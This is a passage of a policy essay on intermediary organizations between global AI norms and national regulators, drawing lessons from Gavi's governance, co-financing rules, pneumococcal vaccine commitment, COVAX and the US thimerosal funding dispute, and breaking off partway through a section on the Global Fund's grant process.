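# Intermediary organizations between global AI standards and national regulators: lessons from Gavi, the Global Fund and regional medicines agencies

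## What does an intermediary organization do between a global rule and a national regulator?

Regulatory intermediaries are organizations that work between those who make a rule and those who must apply or obey it. Some explain the rule to those it binds, some help them pay to comply, and others inspect or certify compliance. A private auditor who checks a factory against a safety standard is an intermediary, and so is a fund that buys vaccines for a country on condition that it follows international medical advice.

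Some of the best-documented intermediary organizations work in health. Gavi helps poorer countries buy vaccines, and the Global Fund finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The European Medicines Agency assesses drugs for the European Union (EU), and smaller regional bodies do related work in Africa and the Caribbean. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has intermediaries too, some only a few years old. Whether the older bodies offer useful lessons for them depends on what each one does and for whom.

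Intermediary organizations work between the committees that write international rules and the public authorities that enforce them. Only the authorities can fine a company, recall a product or ban a practice, and many have the legal powers to do so but lack the staff, money or expertise to use them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives national offices strong powers, but most member states were late in naming those offices. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, may demand documents from a company, evaluate its AI system and fine it. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name such an authority and a notifying authority, which approves the assessors who examine high-risk systems before sale. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk and tracks the Act,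 counted nine states that had named both, twelve that had made partial progress and six that had named neither.

These counts of appointments are a crude measure of ability. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023 but still falls in the middle group, because its notifying authority exists only in a draft law. The Act also obliges governments to give their authorities adequate staff, money and technical means, and naming an office does not alone meet that duty. Yet Cabas Arráiz (2026) argues in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* that effective enforcement depends on these national bodies. The main exception is general-purpose models such as GPT-5, which the European Commission's AI Office supervises itself.

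Evidence from outside the EU is thinner but suggests the same. A 2026 survey of the financial sector, conducted with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and others, covered 130 central banks and regulators. Only 24% collected any information on AI adoption in their industry, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, PYMNTS reported. Financial supervisors tend to be among the better-funded regulators, so other regulators may well know less. Harish Natarajan, a World Bank manager, said at the survey's launch that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to build AI into their own work, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. The second Global Index on Responsible AI compared 135 countries up to September 2025. Many had adopted strategies and laws without the institutions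 or enforcement tools to back them, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

### Where AI norms come from

AI norms come from several bodies, and few are binding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards, which are voluntary for firms unless a law or contract requires them. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, are political commitments without legal force, as are UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the G7's Hiroshima process for advanced AI.

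The United Nations has added an international scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Analysts at Chatham House, a London policy institute, doubt that the UN can override a government that disagrees with it about technology. They also see a danger that its consensus decision-making will weaken AI agreements to whatever every state will accept.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has written an AI treaty that creates legal duties. The treaty takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By 15 June 2026 it had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026) but only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU's AI Act does bind companies, but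 it is a regional law that covers AI placed on the European market.

### Boundary organizations

One influential account of intermediary organizations comes from research on scientific advice. Scholars of science had argued since the 1970s that no fixed method separates science from politics, and that people on both sides keep redrawing the line to suit their purposes. As a result, politicians can dictate findings, or experts can present political choices as technical ones. The political scientist David Guston proposed that a certain kind of organization, which he called a boundary organization, could keep the line stable.

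*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three criteria for a boundary organization, which works between science and politics. It must give both sides the opportunity, and sometimes a reason, to make and use shared tools. People from both sides must take part, usually with professionals who mediate between them. It must also answer separately to each side. The report's example of a shared tool is a patent, which a scientist can use to prove who made a discovery first and a politician can use as evidence that public research money produced something.

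Guston took the last and most important test from principal-agent theory. The theory studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, but cannot fully see what the agent knows or does. Principals usually respond with incentives and monitoring. A boundary organization has two principals with different demands, and it succeeds if both continue to find it useful. Guston argues that depending on both makes the organization more stable, because neither principal can draw it to its own side without the other noticing.

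The workshop's cases show how this can work and how it can end. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which supports and reviews research on air pollution. Each would have reason to distrust a study that the other alone had paid for. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, was known for political neutrality, but a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Guston and colleagues attribute the closure mainly to budget cutting. Whatever the motive, satisfying two audiences did not protect the office, because a single legislature controlled its budget.

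Guston developed the idea for American institutions, where science and politics are fairly separate. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* challenges its use in international relations, arguing that the actors there do not fit the model of two communities with one organization between them. The objection also applies to AI. A committee that writes AI standards may include company engineers, civil servants, academics and campaigners from a dozen countries, and several of them may hold two of those roles at once. The test of double accountability is still useful if one first establishes how many principals there are and who they are.

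### Regulator, intermediary, target

Guston's concept concerns the movement of knowledge and is of little help with inspections, certificates or grants. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) offers a broader model that covers them. It adds an intermediary (I) between the two parties in the usual picture of regulation, a regulator (R) who makes a rule and a target (T) whose behaviour the rule should change. R then acts on T through I. Almost anyone can be the intermediary, including a certification company, a campaign group, a network of agencies, or even a state that presses other states to comply with a UN Security Council mandate.

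A regulator brings in an intermediary because it lacks some capacity that the intermediary has. Abbott and colleagues list such capacities as the ability to work in the field, expertise, independence and legitimacy, and note that an organization may have plenty of one in one setting and none in another. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has too few inspectors to check all imported food, so it enlists independent organizations to accredit private auditors, who monitor the imports.

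The model needs two links when it is applied to global rules and national regulators. In the outer link, an international body makes the rule and an intermediary carries it to the national regulator, the target whose practice should change. In the inner link, that regulator makes or applies the rule, and companies are the target. Either link can fail. A medicines authority may never adopt the international standard, or it may adopt the standard in full but never inspect a factory.

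One of the main policy lessons in Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal's *Enriching the RIT framework* is that much depends on who chooses the intermediary. When the regulator appoints and pays the intermediary, it gains a means of control but may weaken the independence that made the intermediary useful. When the target pays, as in many private certification schemes, it can look for a lenient auditor. Professional reputation, compulsory rotation of auditors and accreditation by an outside body can reduce that risk.

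Intermediaries also form chains. An auditor checks the company, an accreditation body checks the auditor, and someone may then have to vouch for the accreditation body. Each extra link adds a check but also separates the rule-maker further from the company, so the rule-maker learns less about what the company does.

In other cases several rule-makers work at once. A food producer may have to satisfy several governments, an industry code and a private label, each with its own inspectors. The rule-makers' demands tend to converge if the same auditing firm works for all of them. When different auditors read a single rule differently, companies have an excuse to argue that compliance costs too much or is impossible.

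Intermediaries also influence the rule-makers. Auditors who certify fisheries for the Marine Stewardship Council, a private scheme for sustainable fishing, learn where its rules fail in practice and use that knowledge to press for changes. Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019), in *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*, discuss this case and suggest that such informal roles may matter more than the official ones. They observe that transnational rule-makers cannot use the force of a state, so they rely on intermediaries to get their rules adopted. Some intermediaries have an official mandate, such as the auditors who must be accredited before they certify anyone against an ISO standard. Others, such as consultants and companies' own compliance managers, have no mandate from the rule-maker but still decide what a rule means from day to day.

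Abbott and colleagues built the model from case studies and did not measure how common each pattern is. Their hypothesis, which fits AI closely, is that regulators will turn to intermediaries for interpretation most often when a rule is broad or ambiguous, or when it covers very different sectors.

### What happens to a norm on the way

Interpreting a global rule changes it. International lawyers and anthropologists speak of translation when someone turns a general norm into requirements that a particular state can adopt and enforce. Much of the best evidence on translation comes from human rights. The American anthropologist Sally Engle Merry followed the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) through several countries, and called the way local people recast its ideas in terms that make sense at home "vernacularization".

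Under CEDAW, which dates from 1979, governments send a report to a committee of experts every four years. The committee replies with criticism and advice, and women's organizations may file a "shadow report" on whatever the government left out (Nadesan 2023, *Friction and AI Governance*). The committee cannot compel a state to act, so its advice has effect only if someone in the country takes it up.

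The CEDAW committee reviewed Fiji in January 2002. Merry's research covered the dispute that followed over bulubulu, a village custom of apology and reconciliation that families had also used in cases of rape. The committee saw the custom as an obstacle between victims and the courts. But Fijian villages also use bulubulu to settle other quarrels, so a general attack on it sounded like an attack on village life. Merry gave a largely practical explanation, which was that a committee reviewing eight countries in two weeks has no time to learn what a custom does in its own setting.

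Someone who knew both settings might have narrowed the argument to the claim that an apology should not replace a prosecution for rape. Translators contribute this kind of adjustment, but the more closely they fit a norm to local habits, the less change it may require.

Nadesan describes one such organization, International Women's Rights Action Watch, which began in 1986 with a newsletter that explained the CEDAW process. It later trained local groups, helped them write reports, booked their flights and accompanied them to the hearings. She credits it with much of the convention's influence and proposes something similar for AI, so that people with knowledge of rights or of a particular community could take part without first becoming AI experts. Her opinion essay does not compare countries where the organization was active with countries where it was not, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

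The Council of Europe's AI treaty shows that states also translate international rules into national ones. One clause obliges each party to address the risks that private companies create but lets it choose the method. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway undertook to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". Companies in the three places could end up with quite different duties under the same clause.

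### Five tasks

Abbott and colleagues divide regulation into stages and place most intermediaries in the later stages of implementation, monitoring and enforcement. Implementation covers several kinds of help that require different skills and budgets. Separating these gives five tasks in all for comparing a vaccine fund, a medicines agency and an AI testing institute.

| Task | What the intermediary does | Example |
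|---|---|---|
| Interpret the rule | Turns a general norm into guidance, criteria or model texts that a regulator can use | A guide to what "adequate testing" means for hospital software |
| Equip the regulator | Trains staff, lends experts, shares data or laboratories | Courses for officials who will supervise AI |
| Pay | Funds the work, usually on conditions | A grant for a vaccine programme that follows international advice |
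| Check | Inspects, audits, tests or certifies | Private auditors who monitor food imports |
| Report or punish | Publishes failures, or withdraws a label, a certificate or money | A shadow report to the CEDAW committee |

Equipping national regulators attracts the least attention of these tasks, and the figures on national authorities suggest that AI regulators badly need it. The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure does this work with UNESCO through Supervising AI by Competent Authorities, a project funded by the European Commission. The project's report, which draws on practitioners from front-line supervision, concludes that building this capacity means changing an institution as well as teaching its staff techniques.

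Some of these tasks conflict when one organization does them all. A body that trains a regulator and later inspects it is judging the results of its own training. A body that funds a programme and then evaluates it has a motive to report success, because its donors want to see it. Separating the tasks also has a drawback. An inspector with no funding to offer and no certificate to withdraw can only publish its findings and hope that a court, a newspaper or a parliament acts on them.

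### Legitimacy, accountability and capture

An intermediary can do all five tasks well and still fail because nobody accepts it, nobody can correct it, or someone else effectively controls it.

Legitimacy is a body's accepted right to make or shape rules. It depends on who takes part, how the body decides and what it achieves. For example, if an institute writes AI testing guides for forty countries but draws its whole board from four of them, regulators in the other thirty-six may refuse to use the guides, even if the guides are excellent.

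Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. If an agency publishes a frank annual report but no one has the power to reject it, the agency is transparent but not accountable.

Capture is the steady bending of a body's decisions towards the interest of one party. Three parties matter most here:

- **Industry.** A certifier passes nearly every AI system it sees, because a company that fails can take its business to a rival certifier.
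- **A funder.** A training centre drops its course on facial recognition after the foundation that covers most of its budget objects.
- **A state.** A regional testing laboratory keeps postponing bad results about companies from the country that hosts it.

Abbott and colleagues use "capture" more widely, for any case in which one actor in the system dominates another. In this sense an intermediary can also capture its regulator, which is a less obvious danger. Inspection firms, for example, prefer document audits to field visits because document audits cost less and give more consistent results. They therefore lobby for rules that an auditor can check from a desk, whether or not those rules protect anyone. Some intermediaries escape their regulator's control altogether, as credit rating agencies did according to Kruck (2017). But an independent intermediary may also expose a regulator that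 has grown too close to the companies it supervises.

Capture is easier to suspect than to prove. A large share of industry money in a budget shows that companies have an opportunity to influence decisions. Proving capture would require evidence that the decisions themselves are biased, for instance that a body treats its paying clients more leniently than comparable firms that pay nothing. The same standard applies to foundations and governments, whose money tends to attract less suspicion.

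Gavi and the Global Fund are mainly worth studying for how they use money to influence governments. Both finance health programmes, and neither is a regulator. They do not license vaccines, close factories or fine ministries. If a government breaks the terms of a grant, they can delay, redirect or stop the money, but a government that does not need the money can ignore them. Their history is good evidence on how funding conditions affect states and who controls a funding organization, but the medicines agencies are a closer comparison for how law is enforced.

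## How does Gavi turn vaccine recommendations into national programmes, and who steers it?

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, grew out of concern in the late 1990s that immunisation had stalled elsewhere while children in rich countries were getting expensive new vaccines. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) describes a World Bank summit in March 1998 where an industry representative asked why companies should invest in an AIDS vaccine when nobody was buying existing vaccines for developing countries. The Gates Foundation then offered $750 million over five years, and Gavi's board first met in October 1999. Gavi has been a Swiss foundation, based in Geneva, since 2009. It is not an intergovernmental organization, but Switzerland grants it privileges and immunities.

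### From a WHO recommendation to a clinic

The malaria vaccine R21, which Oxford University developed and the Serum Institute of India makes, is a useful example of the process. The World Health Organization (WHO) acts first. It recommends who should receive a vaccine and on what schedule, and it prequalifies a particular manufacturer's product after checking its quality, safety and efficacy. WHO recommended R21 in October 2023 and prequalified it that December, but neither step obliges a government to do anything.

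Gavi's board decides which types of vaccine to fund. It agreed to fund malaria vaccines in December 2021, soon after WHO recommended the first one, RTS,S. A government that wants the vaccine then applies, and an Independent Review Committee judges whether the country can manage it alongside the vaccines it already gives. The board appoints the reviewers and can excuse countries from review. According to its minutes, in December 2025 it waived a new review for countries extending or reprogramming health-system grants that were already approved (Gavi, 2025).

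Countries may buy the vaccines themselves, but nearly all ask UNICEF, the UN children's agency, to buy for them with Gavi's money. UNICEF buys only vaccines that meet WHO's quality standards. Pooled orders give it more bargaining power than any one poor country, but its financial rules forbid long contracts unless the cash is already in its account. Klabbers describes how Gavi therefore began guaranteeing purchase volumes from its own balance sheet. A 2013 guarantee helped cut the price of a five-in-one childhood vaccine from an average of $2.17 a dose the year before to $1.19. Gavi and UNICEF reached a similar deal for the malaria vaccine R21 in November 2025. According to UNICEF USA's *Gavi and UNICEF announce equitable pricing deal for malaria vaccine* (2025), it should save up to $90 million, enough for 30 million more doses and up to 7 million more children.

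Côte d'Ivoire began giving the R21 malaria vaccine in July 2024. By 31 May 2026, 25 countries had introduced a malaria vaccine, and 13 of them were reaching 85–100% of eligible children in areas of moderate and high transmission, according to Gavi's *Strategy, Programmes and Partnerships* (2026).

In December 2025 Gavi's board limited its malaria support to 70% of the moderate- and high-transmission areas in each country. Countries above that level have 2026 as a grace period, and then Gavi will reduce its support over two years. A health ministry that wants to go on vaccinating in all of these areas will have to pay for the remaining districts itself. WHO's advice has not changed, but Gavi's budget decision now affects how much of it a poor country can follow. This is translation in the sense of the previous section, although here the change comes from the funder rather than from local custom.

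### What a country pays

Governments must pay part of the cost of the vaccines Gavi supports, an arrangement Gavi calls co-financing. Gavi's *Co-financing Policy* (2026) sets the rules for 2026–2030, and the board has since amended it for vaccination campaigns from 2027. What a country owes depends mainly on its phase, which depends on its national income per person.

| Phase | Routine vaccines | Vaccines for preventive campaigns, from 2027 |
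|---|---|---|
| Initial self-financing (the poorest countries) | $0.20 a dose, with no yearly rise; for some vaccines, a share of the price | 2% of the price |
| Preparatory transition | A share of the price that rises by 15% a year, up to 80% | 10% |
| Accelerated transition | A share that rises in equal steps to 100% | 20% |

The 15% rise applies to the share itself, so a country paying 20% of the price one year pays 23% the next. Suppose a country buys only one vaccine, 3 million doses a year at $1.20 each, for $3.6 million a year. In the phase for the poorest countries, it pays $0.20 a dose, or $600,000, about 17% of the cost. It pays the same in its first year of preparatory transition. After five yearly rises it pays about 33%, or $1.2 million. If it then enters accelerated transition, its share rises to about 39% in the first year and by nearly 8 percentage points a year after that.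 In the ninth year Gavi's support ends and the country pays the full $3.6 million.

In practice, bills also grow because countries add vaccines. According to Nguyen's *Sustainable finance for immunization and Gavi transition* (2025), Côte d'Ivoire paid $197,000 in 2009, $970,000 in 2015 and $2.9 million in 2022, the year it entered accelerated transition. Its obligation for 2025 was about $12 million for seven vaccine programmes. The projected bill for 2030, when it is due to pay the full cost, is about $35 million, nearly three times the 2025 figure, or growth of about 24% a year. That projection assumed nine programmes, but a later version of the slides from Immunization Economics' *Sustainable finance for immunization and Gavi transition* (2025) assumed ten for about the same total, so the figure is approximate.

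A country that has not paid by 31 December is in default, unless Gavi has agreed to use the country's own fiscal year. Gavi will not approve new vaccines for a country in default and may suspend its health-system funds. If the country is in default for more than a year, Gavi stops supporting the vaccine concerned until the country has paid its arrears, unless the board makes an exception. A country in conflict or after a disaster can apply for a waiver of up to three years.

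In 2025 countries contributed $301 million, 18% more than in 2024, and all met their payment obligations except six with humanitarian waivers. About a fifth of the money came from World Bank loans, and Nigeria accounted for 93% of those loans. At the December 2025 board meeting, one member asked Gavi to report domestic and external money separately. Sania Nishtar, Gavi's chief executive, agreed to explore this but said that countries may count concessional loans as domestic resources. A government that borrows to pay meets its obligation but may not have set aside lasting funding for vaccines in its budget. Angola and Timor-Leste both left Gavi support in 2018 and became eligible again in 2026, Angola because Gavi raised its income threshold and Timor-Leste because its income fell sharply.

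Under the flat $0.20 payment, a poor government paid the same for an expensive vaccine as for a cheap one, so it had little reason to ask for the cheaper product. According to Gavi's *What is co-financing?*, the poorest countries now pay a share of the price of pneumococcal and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines, a change meant partly to encourage cost-effective choices.

### The board, seat by seat

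Gavi's board approves these rules and decides which vaccines to support. As of May 2026, it had 28 members, 27 of them with a vote (Gavi, 2026).

| Who holds the seat | Seats | Term |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | 1 | Permanent |
| UNICEF | 1 | Permanent |
| World Bank | 1 | Permanent |
| Gates Foundation | 1 | Permanent |
| Governments of countries that Gavi supports | 5 | Fixed |
| Donor governments | 5 | Fixed |
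| Vaccine makers from industrialised countries | 1 | Fixed |
| Vaccine makers from developing countries | 1 | Fixed |
| Civil society organizations | 1 | Fixed |
| Research and technical health institutes | 1 | Fixed |
| Independent individuals | 9 | Fixed |
| Gavi's chief executive | 1 (no vote) | While in office |

Recipient and donor governments each have five board seats but fill them differently. Donors divide theirs according to how much each has pledged for the current strategy period, a Gavi spokesperson said in Devex's *Scoop*. The United States lost its place because it had made no pledge. The Gates Foundation, which had committed $4.1 billion by June 2022, has the only permanent seat not held by a UN agency or the World Bank. It also has its own seat on the committee that vets board candidates, while WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank share one and the two groups of vaccine makers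 share another, according to Gavi's *Governance Committee Charter*.

Gavi's *Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* (2020) requires members to declare personal, financial and organizational interests when they join, every year, and whenever a new one arises. A member who moves from one organization on the board to another is still treated as having the old conflict for 12 months. Members from recipient governments may vote on everything except decisions specifically about their own country. Members who break the rules can be removed.

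Gavi has relaxed its rules on companies' role in board decisions. In 2011 vaccine makers had to leave the room before the board discussed whether to fund vaccines against new diseases. They complained that they could have given useful information, such as how long production takes. Vaccine makers may now stay and speak but not vote, and the same rule covers any organization that stands to receive money from a decision. WHO's legal counsel had argued in 2009 that international organizations were reluctant to have their public mandate treated as a corporate interest.

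The December 2025 meeting illustrates current practice. When the board created a separate vaccine budget for each country, the members for WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, civil society and the research institutes did not vote. The two vaccine makers also abstained on which vaccines Gavi would guarantee. That left at most 20 of the 27 votes on the guaranteed list, six of which belonged to donor governments and the Gates Foundation. The rule restrains those who receive Gavi's money much more than those who provide it, though funders can have interests too. The Gates Foundation, for instance, had paid for technical support to the Indian manufacturer that won the 2013 guarantee.

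### A test for capture: the pneumococcal commitment

The most serious accusation that industry distorts Gavi's decisions concerns the vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion for an advance market commitment. Before poor countries had placed orders, these donors promised to subsidise a suitable vaccine so that companies would have a reason to develop it and build enough factory capacity.

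A company that joined signed a ten-year contract to sell at no more than $3.50 a dose. It also received a $3.50 top-up on each of roughly the first 20% of its doses, so it earned up to $7 a dose at first and an average of at most $4.20 overall. The $1.5 billion could top up about 430 million doses. WHO assessed the vaccines, UNICEF signed the contracts, and the World Bank held the donors' money and guaranteed their pledges.

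Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, objected that the price was too high and that most of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GSK, whose vaccines were already far advanced. It campaigned for a price of $5 per child for all three doses, compared with $10.50 at the ceiling price. MSF's argument on price gained some support after WHO prequalified the Serum Institute's pneumococcal vaccine in December 2019 and the company offered it to Gavi-supported countries at $2 a dose, or $6 per child.

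The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who have defended the commitment, argue that the right design depends on how close a product is to the market. The subsidy has to reward research if nobody has invented the vaccine yet, but if the vaccine is nearly ready, the subsidy has to get companies to build factories large enough to supply poor countries as well as rich ones. Companies hesitate because a buyer can push the price down once the factory exists. On this view, the fact that Pfizer and GSK already had vaccines does not count against the commitment.

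In a 2020 paper the three economists reported that the programme had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, and that coverage rose faster than it had for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. But the vaccine itself, Gavi's ordinary funding and the health workers who gave the vaccine also helped save those lives, and a comparison with one other vaccine cannot separate their effects from the commitment's. The estimate also does not resolve MSF's complaint, since a lower price might have saved the same lives for less money.

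Whether industry captured the decision depends on what the vaccine cost to make. Donors overpaid by a wide margin if production cost $1, but the price ceiling was tight if it cost about $3. Without reliable cost figures, the record fits both capture and donors paying extra for a quick supply. Vaccine makers could have influenced the scheme, since they sat on Gavi's board while donors and their partners designed it. But Gavi and UNICEF later obtained large price cuts on other vaccines, including two-thirds off the rotavirus vaccine in 2012. Gavi's weakness in its first decade seems to have been passivity on prices, and Klabbers notes that even the vaccine industry told Gavi it could have done more.

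Cost is still an issue. Stop Pneumonia's *Dear Health Ministers…Secure PCV 2026* (2026) calls the pneumococcal vaccine the most expensive childhood vaccine and urges governments to consider two doses where coverage is high. Twenty-two countries eligible for Gavi support meet WHO's criteria for switching to two doses.

### The Gates Foundation and health systems

Vaccination depends on refrigerators, nurses and records, so Gavi also funds health systems. Katerini Storeng, a global health researcher at the University of Oslo, studied how that funding developed in a 2014 article based on ethnographic research. She found that people inside and around Gavi disagreed about what strengthening a health system meant. Some meant broad investment in staff and public institutions. She argued that a narrower version prevailed, one favouring technical fixes with measurable results, which she and others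 call the "Gates approach". One former employee told her that Bill Gates had privately dismissed health-system funding as a waste of money.

That is one unnamed person's recollection, and Gavi did keep funding health systems. Other donors also like results they can count. Storeng's evidence is better on how a large funder's preferences shape what staff think is worth proposing than on any particular vote. Gavi's recent budget decisions fit her account in one respect. When money ran short in 2025, the board guaranteed a list of vaccines, while its papers for July 2026 reported significant cuts to cash budgets in nearly all countries and linked them to a lower target for reaching children who have had no routine vaccines. Buying vaccines first is defensible, and the board's choice to do so does not prove that the Gates Foundation caused it.

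### Who answered for COVAX?

COVAX was the scheme through which Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations tried to secure COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world, with UNICEF handling much of the delivery. Its funding model came from the pneumococcal commitment. Nunes (2025), in *I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised*, reports that COVAX delivered about 1.2 billion doses against a target of two billion, though the total depends on the date. COVAX's partners had aimed for two billion by the end of 2021, passed one billion in January 2022, and reported nearly two billion when the scheme closed at the end of 2023. Nunes adds that the poorest countries gained most, but not enough to correct the inequality between rich and poor.

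Formally, Gavi's board was responsible for the purchasing arm. Participating governments had their own councils, which could only advise. Storeng, Antoine de Bengy Puyvallée and Felix Stein called COVAX a "super" public-private partnership because it placed existing partnerships inside a larger one. They argued that this complexity gave drug companies considerable power and made it hard for the public to find out who was responsible for a failure.

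COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India for doses, and in spring 2021 the Indian government restricted vaccine exports as infections surged at home. No COVAX body could penalise India, or the rich countries that had bought up early doses. The governments left waiting held five of the 28 seats on Gavi's board and could complain there, but they could not withdraw money or replace the managers. Donors had more say than these governments. In December 2025 Gavi still held $1.9 billion in a COVAX fund, and the fund's donors could redirect it to other Gavi programmes.

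### The Gavi Leap

While planning for less money after 2025, Gavi also changed how it works, in a set of reforms called the Gavi Leap. The main change for governments is that each country now has its own vaccine budget. Gavi used to approve requests as they arrived, so countries that applied early did better. It now guarantees some vaccines, including those against measles, rotavirus, pneumococcus and HPV. It divides the remaining money according to child mortality and national income, so that poor countries where many children die get more, and governments choose how to spend their share.

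Gavi has also merged many of its grants, moved applications online and cut its staff by a third, Nishtar wrote in an article for Gavi (2026) in November. She said the reforms had not delayed any country's immunisation programme. Countries did have to wait to apply for new vaccines and campaigns, however, because Gavi paused applications in May 2025, not knowing how much donors would give. Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF* reported reduced funding for both UN agencies. Board members warned in December that such cuts could weaken technical help to countries. Gavi is exploring closer cooperation with the Global Fund through a joint task force.

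The reforms give health ministries more choice in how to spend a smaller amount of money. They also make Gavi more dependent on each remaining donor, which matters for the dispute with the United States.

### Thimerosal

Thimerosal is a preservative that contains mercury. Manufacturers add it to multi-dose vials because bacteria and fungi can enter them each time a nurse draws a dose. These vials are cheaper than single-dose ones. About 14% of Gavi's vaccines contain thimerosal (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding*). WHO's reviews have concluded that the small amounts in these vaccines are harmless, and the European Medicines Agency has also found the preservative safe. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has long linked it to autism and other developmental disorders.

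In June 2025 Kennedy said that the United States would stop funding Gavi, worth about $300 million a year, because Gavi ignored vaccine safety. He gave no evidence, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*. Congress had nonetheless set aside $600 million for Gavi for 2025 and 2026, but the administration withheld it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave a different reason for withholding the money, saying that Gavi had refused to supply data and detailed accounts of how it used US funds, as CIDRAP's *RFK Jr holding up distribution of $600 million in vaccines* reported.

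Gavi at first defended the vaccines. At the December 2025 board meeting, a member warned that the United States would suspend its funding and Gavi's access to a US credit line unless Gavi changed its portfolio. The chair of the board's programme committee replied that the evidence supported thimerosal's safety in multi-dose vials. By May 2026, Nishtar was saying Gavi was moving away from vaccines containing thimerosal. In June, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said it was time to re-engage, and on 29 July the State Department and HHS announced the immediate release of the $600 million.

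In their joint statement, the two departments said Gavi had agreed to "make every effort" to replace four kinds of vaccine that contain mercury: those against meningitis A, pneumococcus and hepatitis B, and the five-in-one childhood vaccine. Gavi would also set up a unit in its secretariat to follow vaccine science, including safety. The departments credited Gavi with having already, at their request, stopped promoting and buying COVID-19 vaccines for routine programmes, cut its Geneva staff and reduced its funding of partners, including WHO. They expected the United States to regain its board seat, and said that future money would depend on progress.

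One condition barred US money from reaching WHO through Gavi. Gavi met it through accounting, telling Sassmannshausen that other donors already covered its payments to WHO and that it would spend the US contribution on vaccines, as it had in the past. The condition therefore had little effect by itself. The wider cut in Gavi's payments to partners matters more, because Gavi relies on WHO's judgement at both the start and the middle of its process.

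The sequence looks like a large funder forcing its view on an organization that knew the science contradicted that view, but the administration also had good reason to settle. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate committee that controls spending, credited the reinstatement to pressure from committee members, who had written to Rubio in May. The money would have expired on 30 September, according to CIDRAP's *State Department agrees to reinstate vaccine funding for Gavi*. The administration therefore risked losing the funds and angering senators of both parties, and Gavi's promises allowed it to settle without admitting defeat.

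Gavi said it had supported a six-in-one vaccine and a broader meningitis vaccine since 2023, but that lack of money had slowed the change. Its July 2026 board paper supports this for the six-in-one vaccine, which adds protection against polio and saves children an injection. Nearly all the countries Gavi supports were interested in switching, but Gavi had limited how many could do so because of the price. The paper proposed a faster switch only if the new vaccine cost about the same as the two it would replace and did not raise Gavi's total spending on them.

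Gavi therefore had reasons independent of American pressure for two of the four replacements. Its reply to Sassmannshausen gave no similar history for the pneumococcal and hepatitis B vaccines, where that pressure may have mattered more. Even for those two, Gavi promised to try but set no deadline, and any change still needs the board's approval, willing countries and enough supply.

The price condition offers a practical test of whether a funder has captured the board. If the board speeds up the switch only once manufacturers match the old price, it will have followed its earlier plan. If it pays a premium to remove a preservative that its own experts consider safe, and buys fewer other vaccines as a result, the case for capture will be much stronger. The board next meets on 9–10 December 2026, according to Gavi's *Board papers* (2026).

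## How does the Global Fund hold governments to account, and who holds it to account?

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002, when drugs that kept people with HIV alive were common in rich countries and rare in poor ones. Like Gavi, it is a Swiss foundation based in Geneva. Its grants pay for medicines, but also for salaries, training and outreach, which are harder to track than vaccines. The Fund has no offices in the countries it supports, so it relies on others to propose, run and check each grant.

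### One grant, from proposal to payment

When a low-income country wants money for HIV treatment, the Fund first sends it a letter stating how much it can have over the next three years. The request is then written by a country coordinating mechanism, a national committee of ministries, charities, companies, UN agencies, foreign donors and people living with the diseases the Fund targets. The Fund will not normally accept a request without evidence that the committee consulted widely, which should stop a health minister from writing the plan alone.

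The request goes to the Technical Review Panel, independent experts appointed by the Fund's board. The panel judges whether the plan is sound and advises the board whether to fund it. Even a large country can be rejected. According to *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, the Fund turned down China's HIV proposals twice in 2002 and accepted one in late 2003. But the panel reviews a written plan, which may be well written even if the committee behind it barely met.

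Once the board approves the grant, the money goes to a principal recipient, which the committee nominates to run the programme. This may be the health ministry, a charity or a UN agency, and it usually passes some of the money on to smaller organizations. Where the Fund distrusts a country's financial systems, it can insist on a recipient from outside government. Only UN agencies have held the role in South Sudan, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *The African constituencies are requesting two additional voting seats*. Using an outside recipient protects the money but gives the ministry little practice in managing it.

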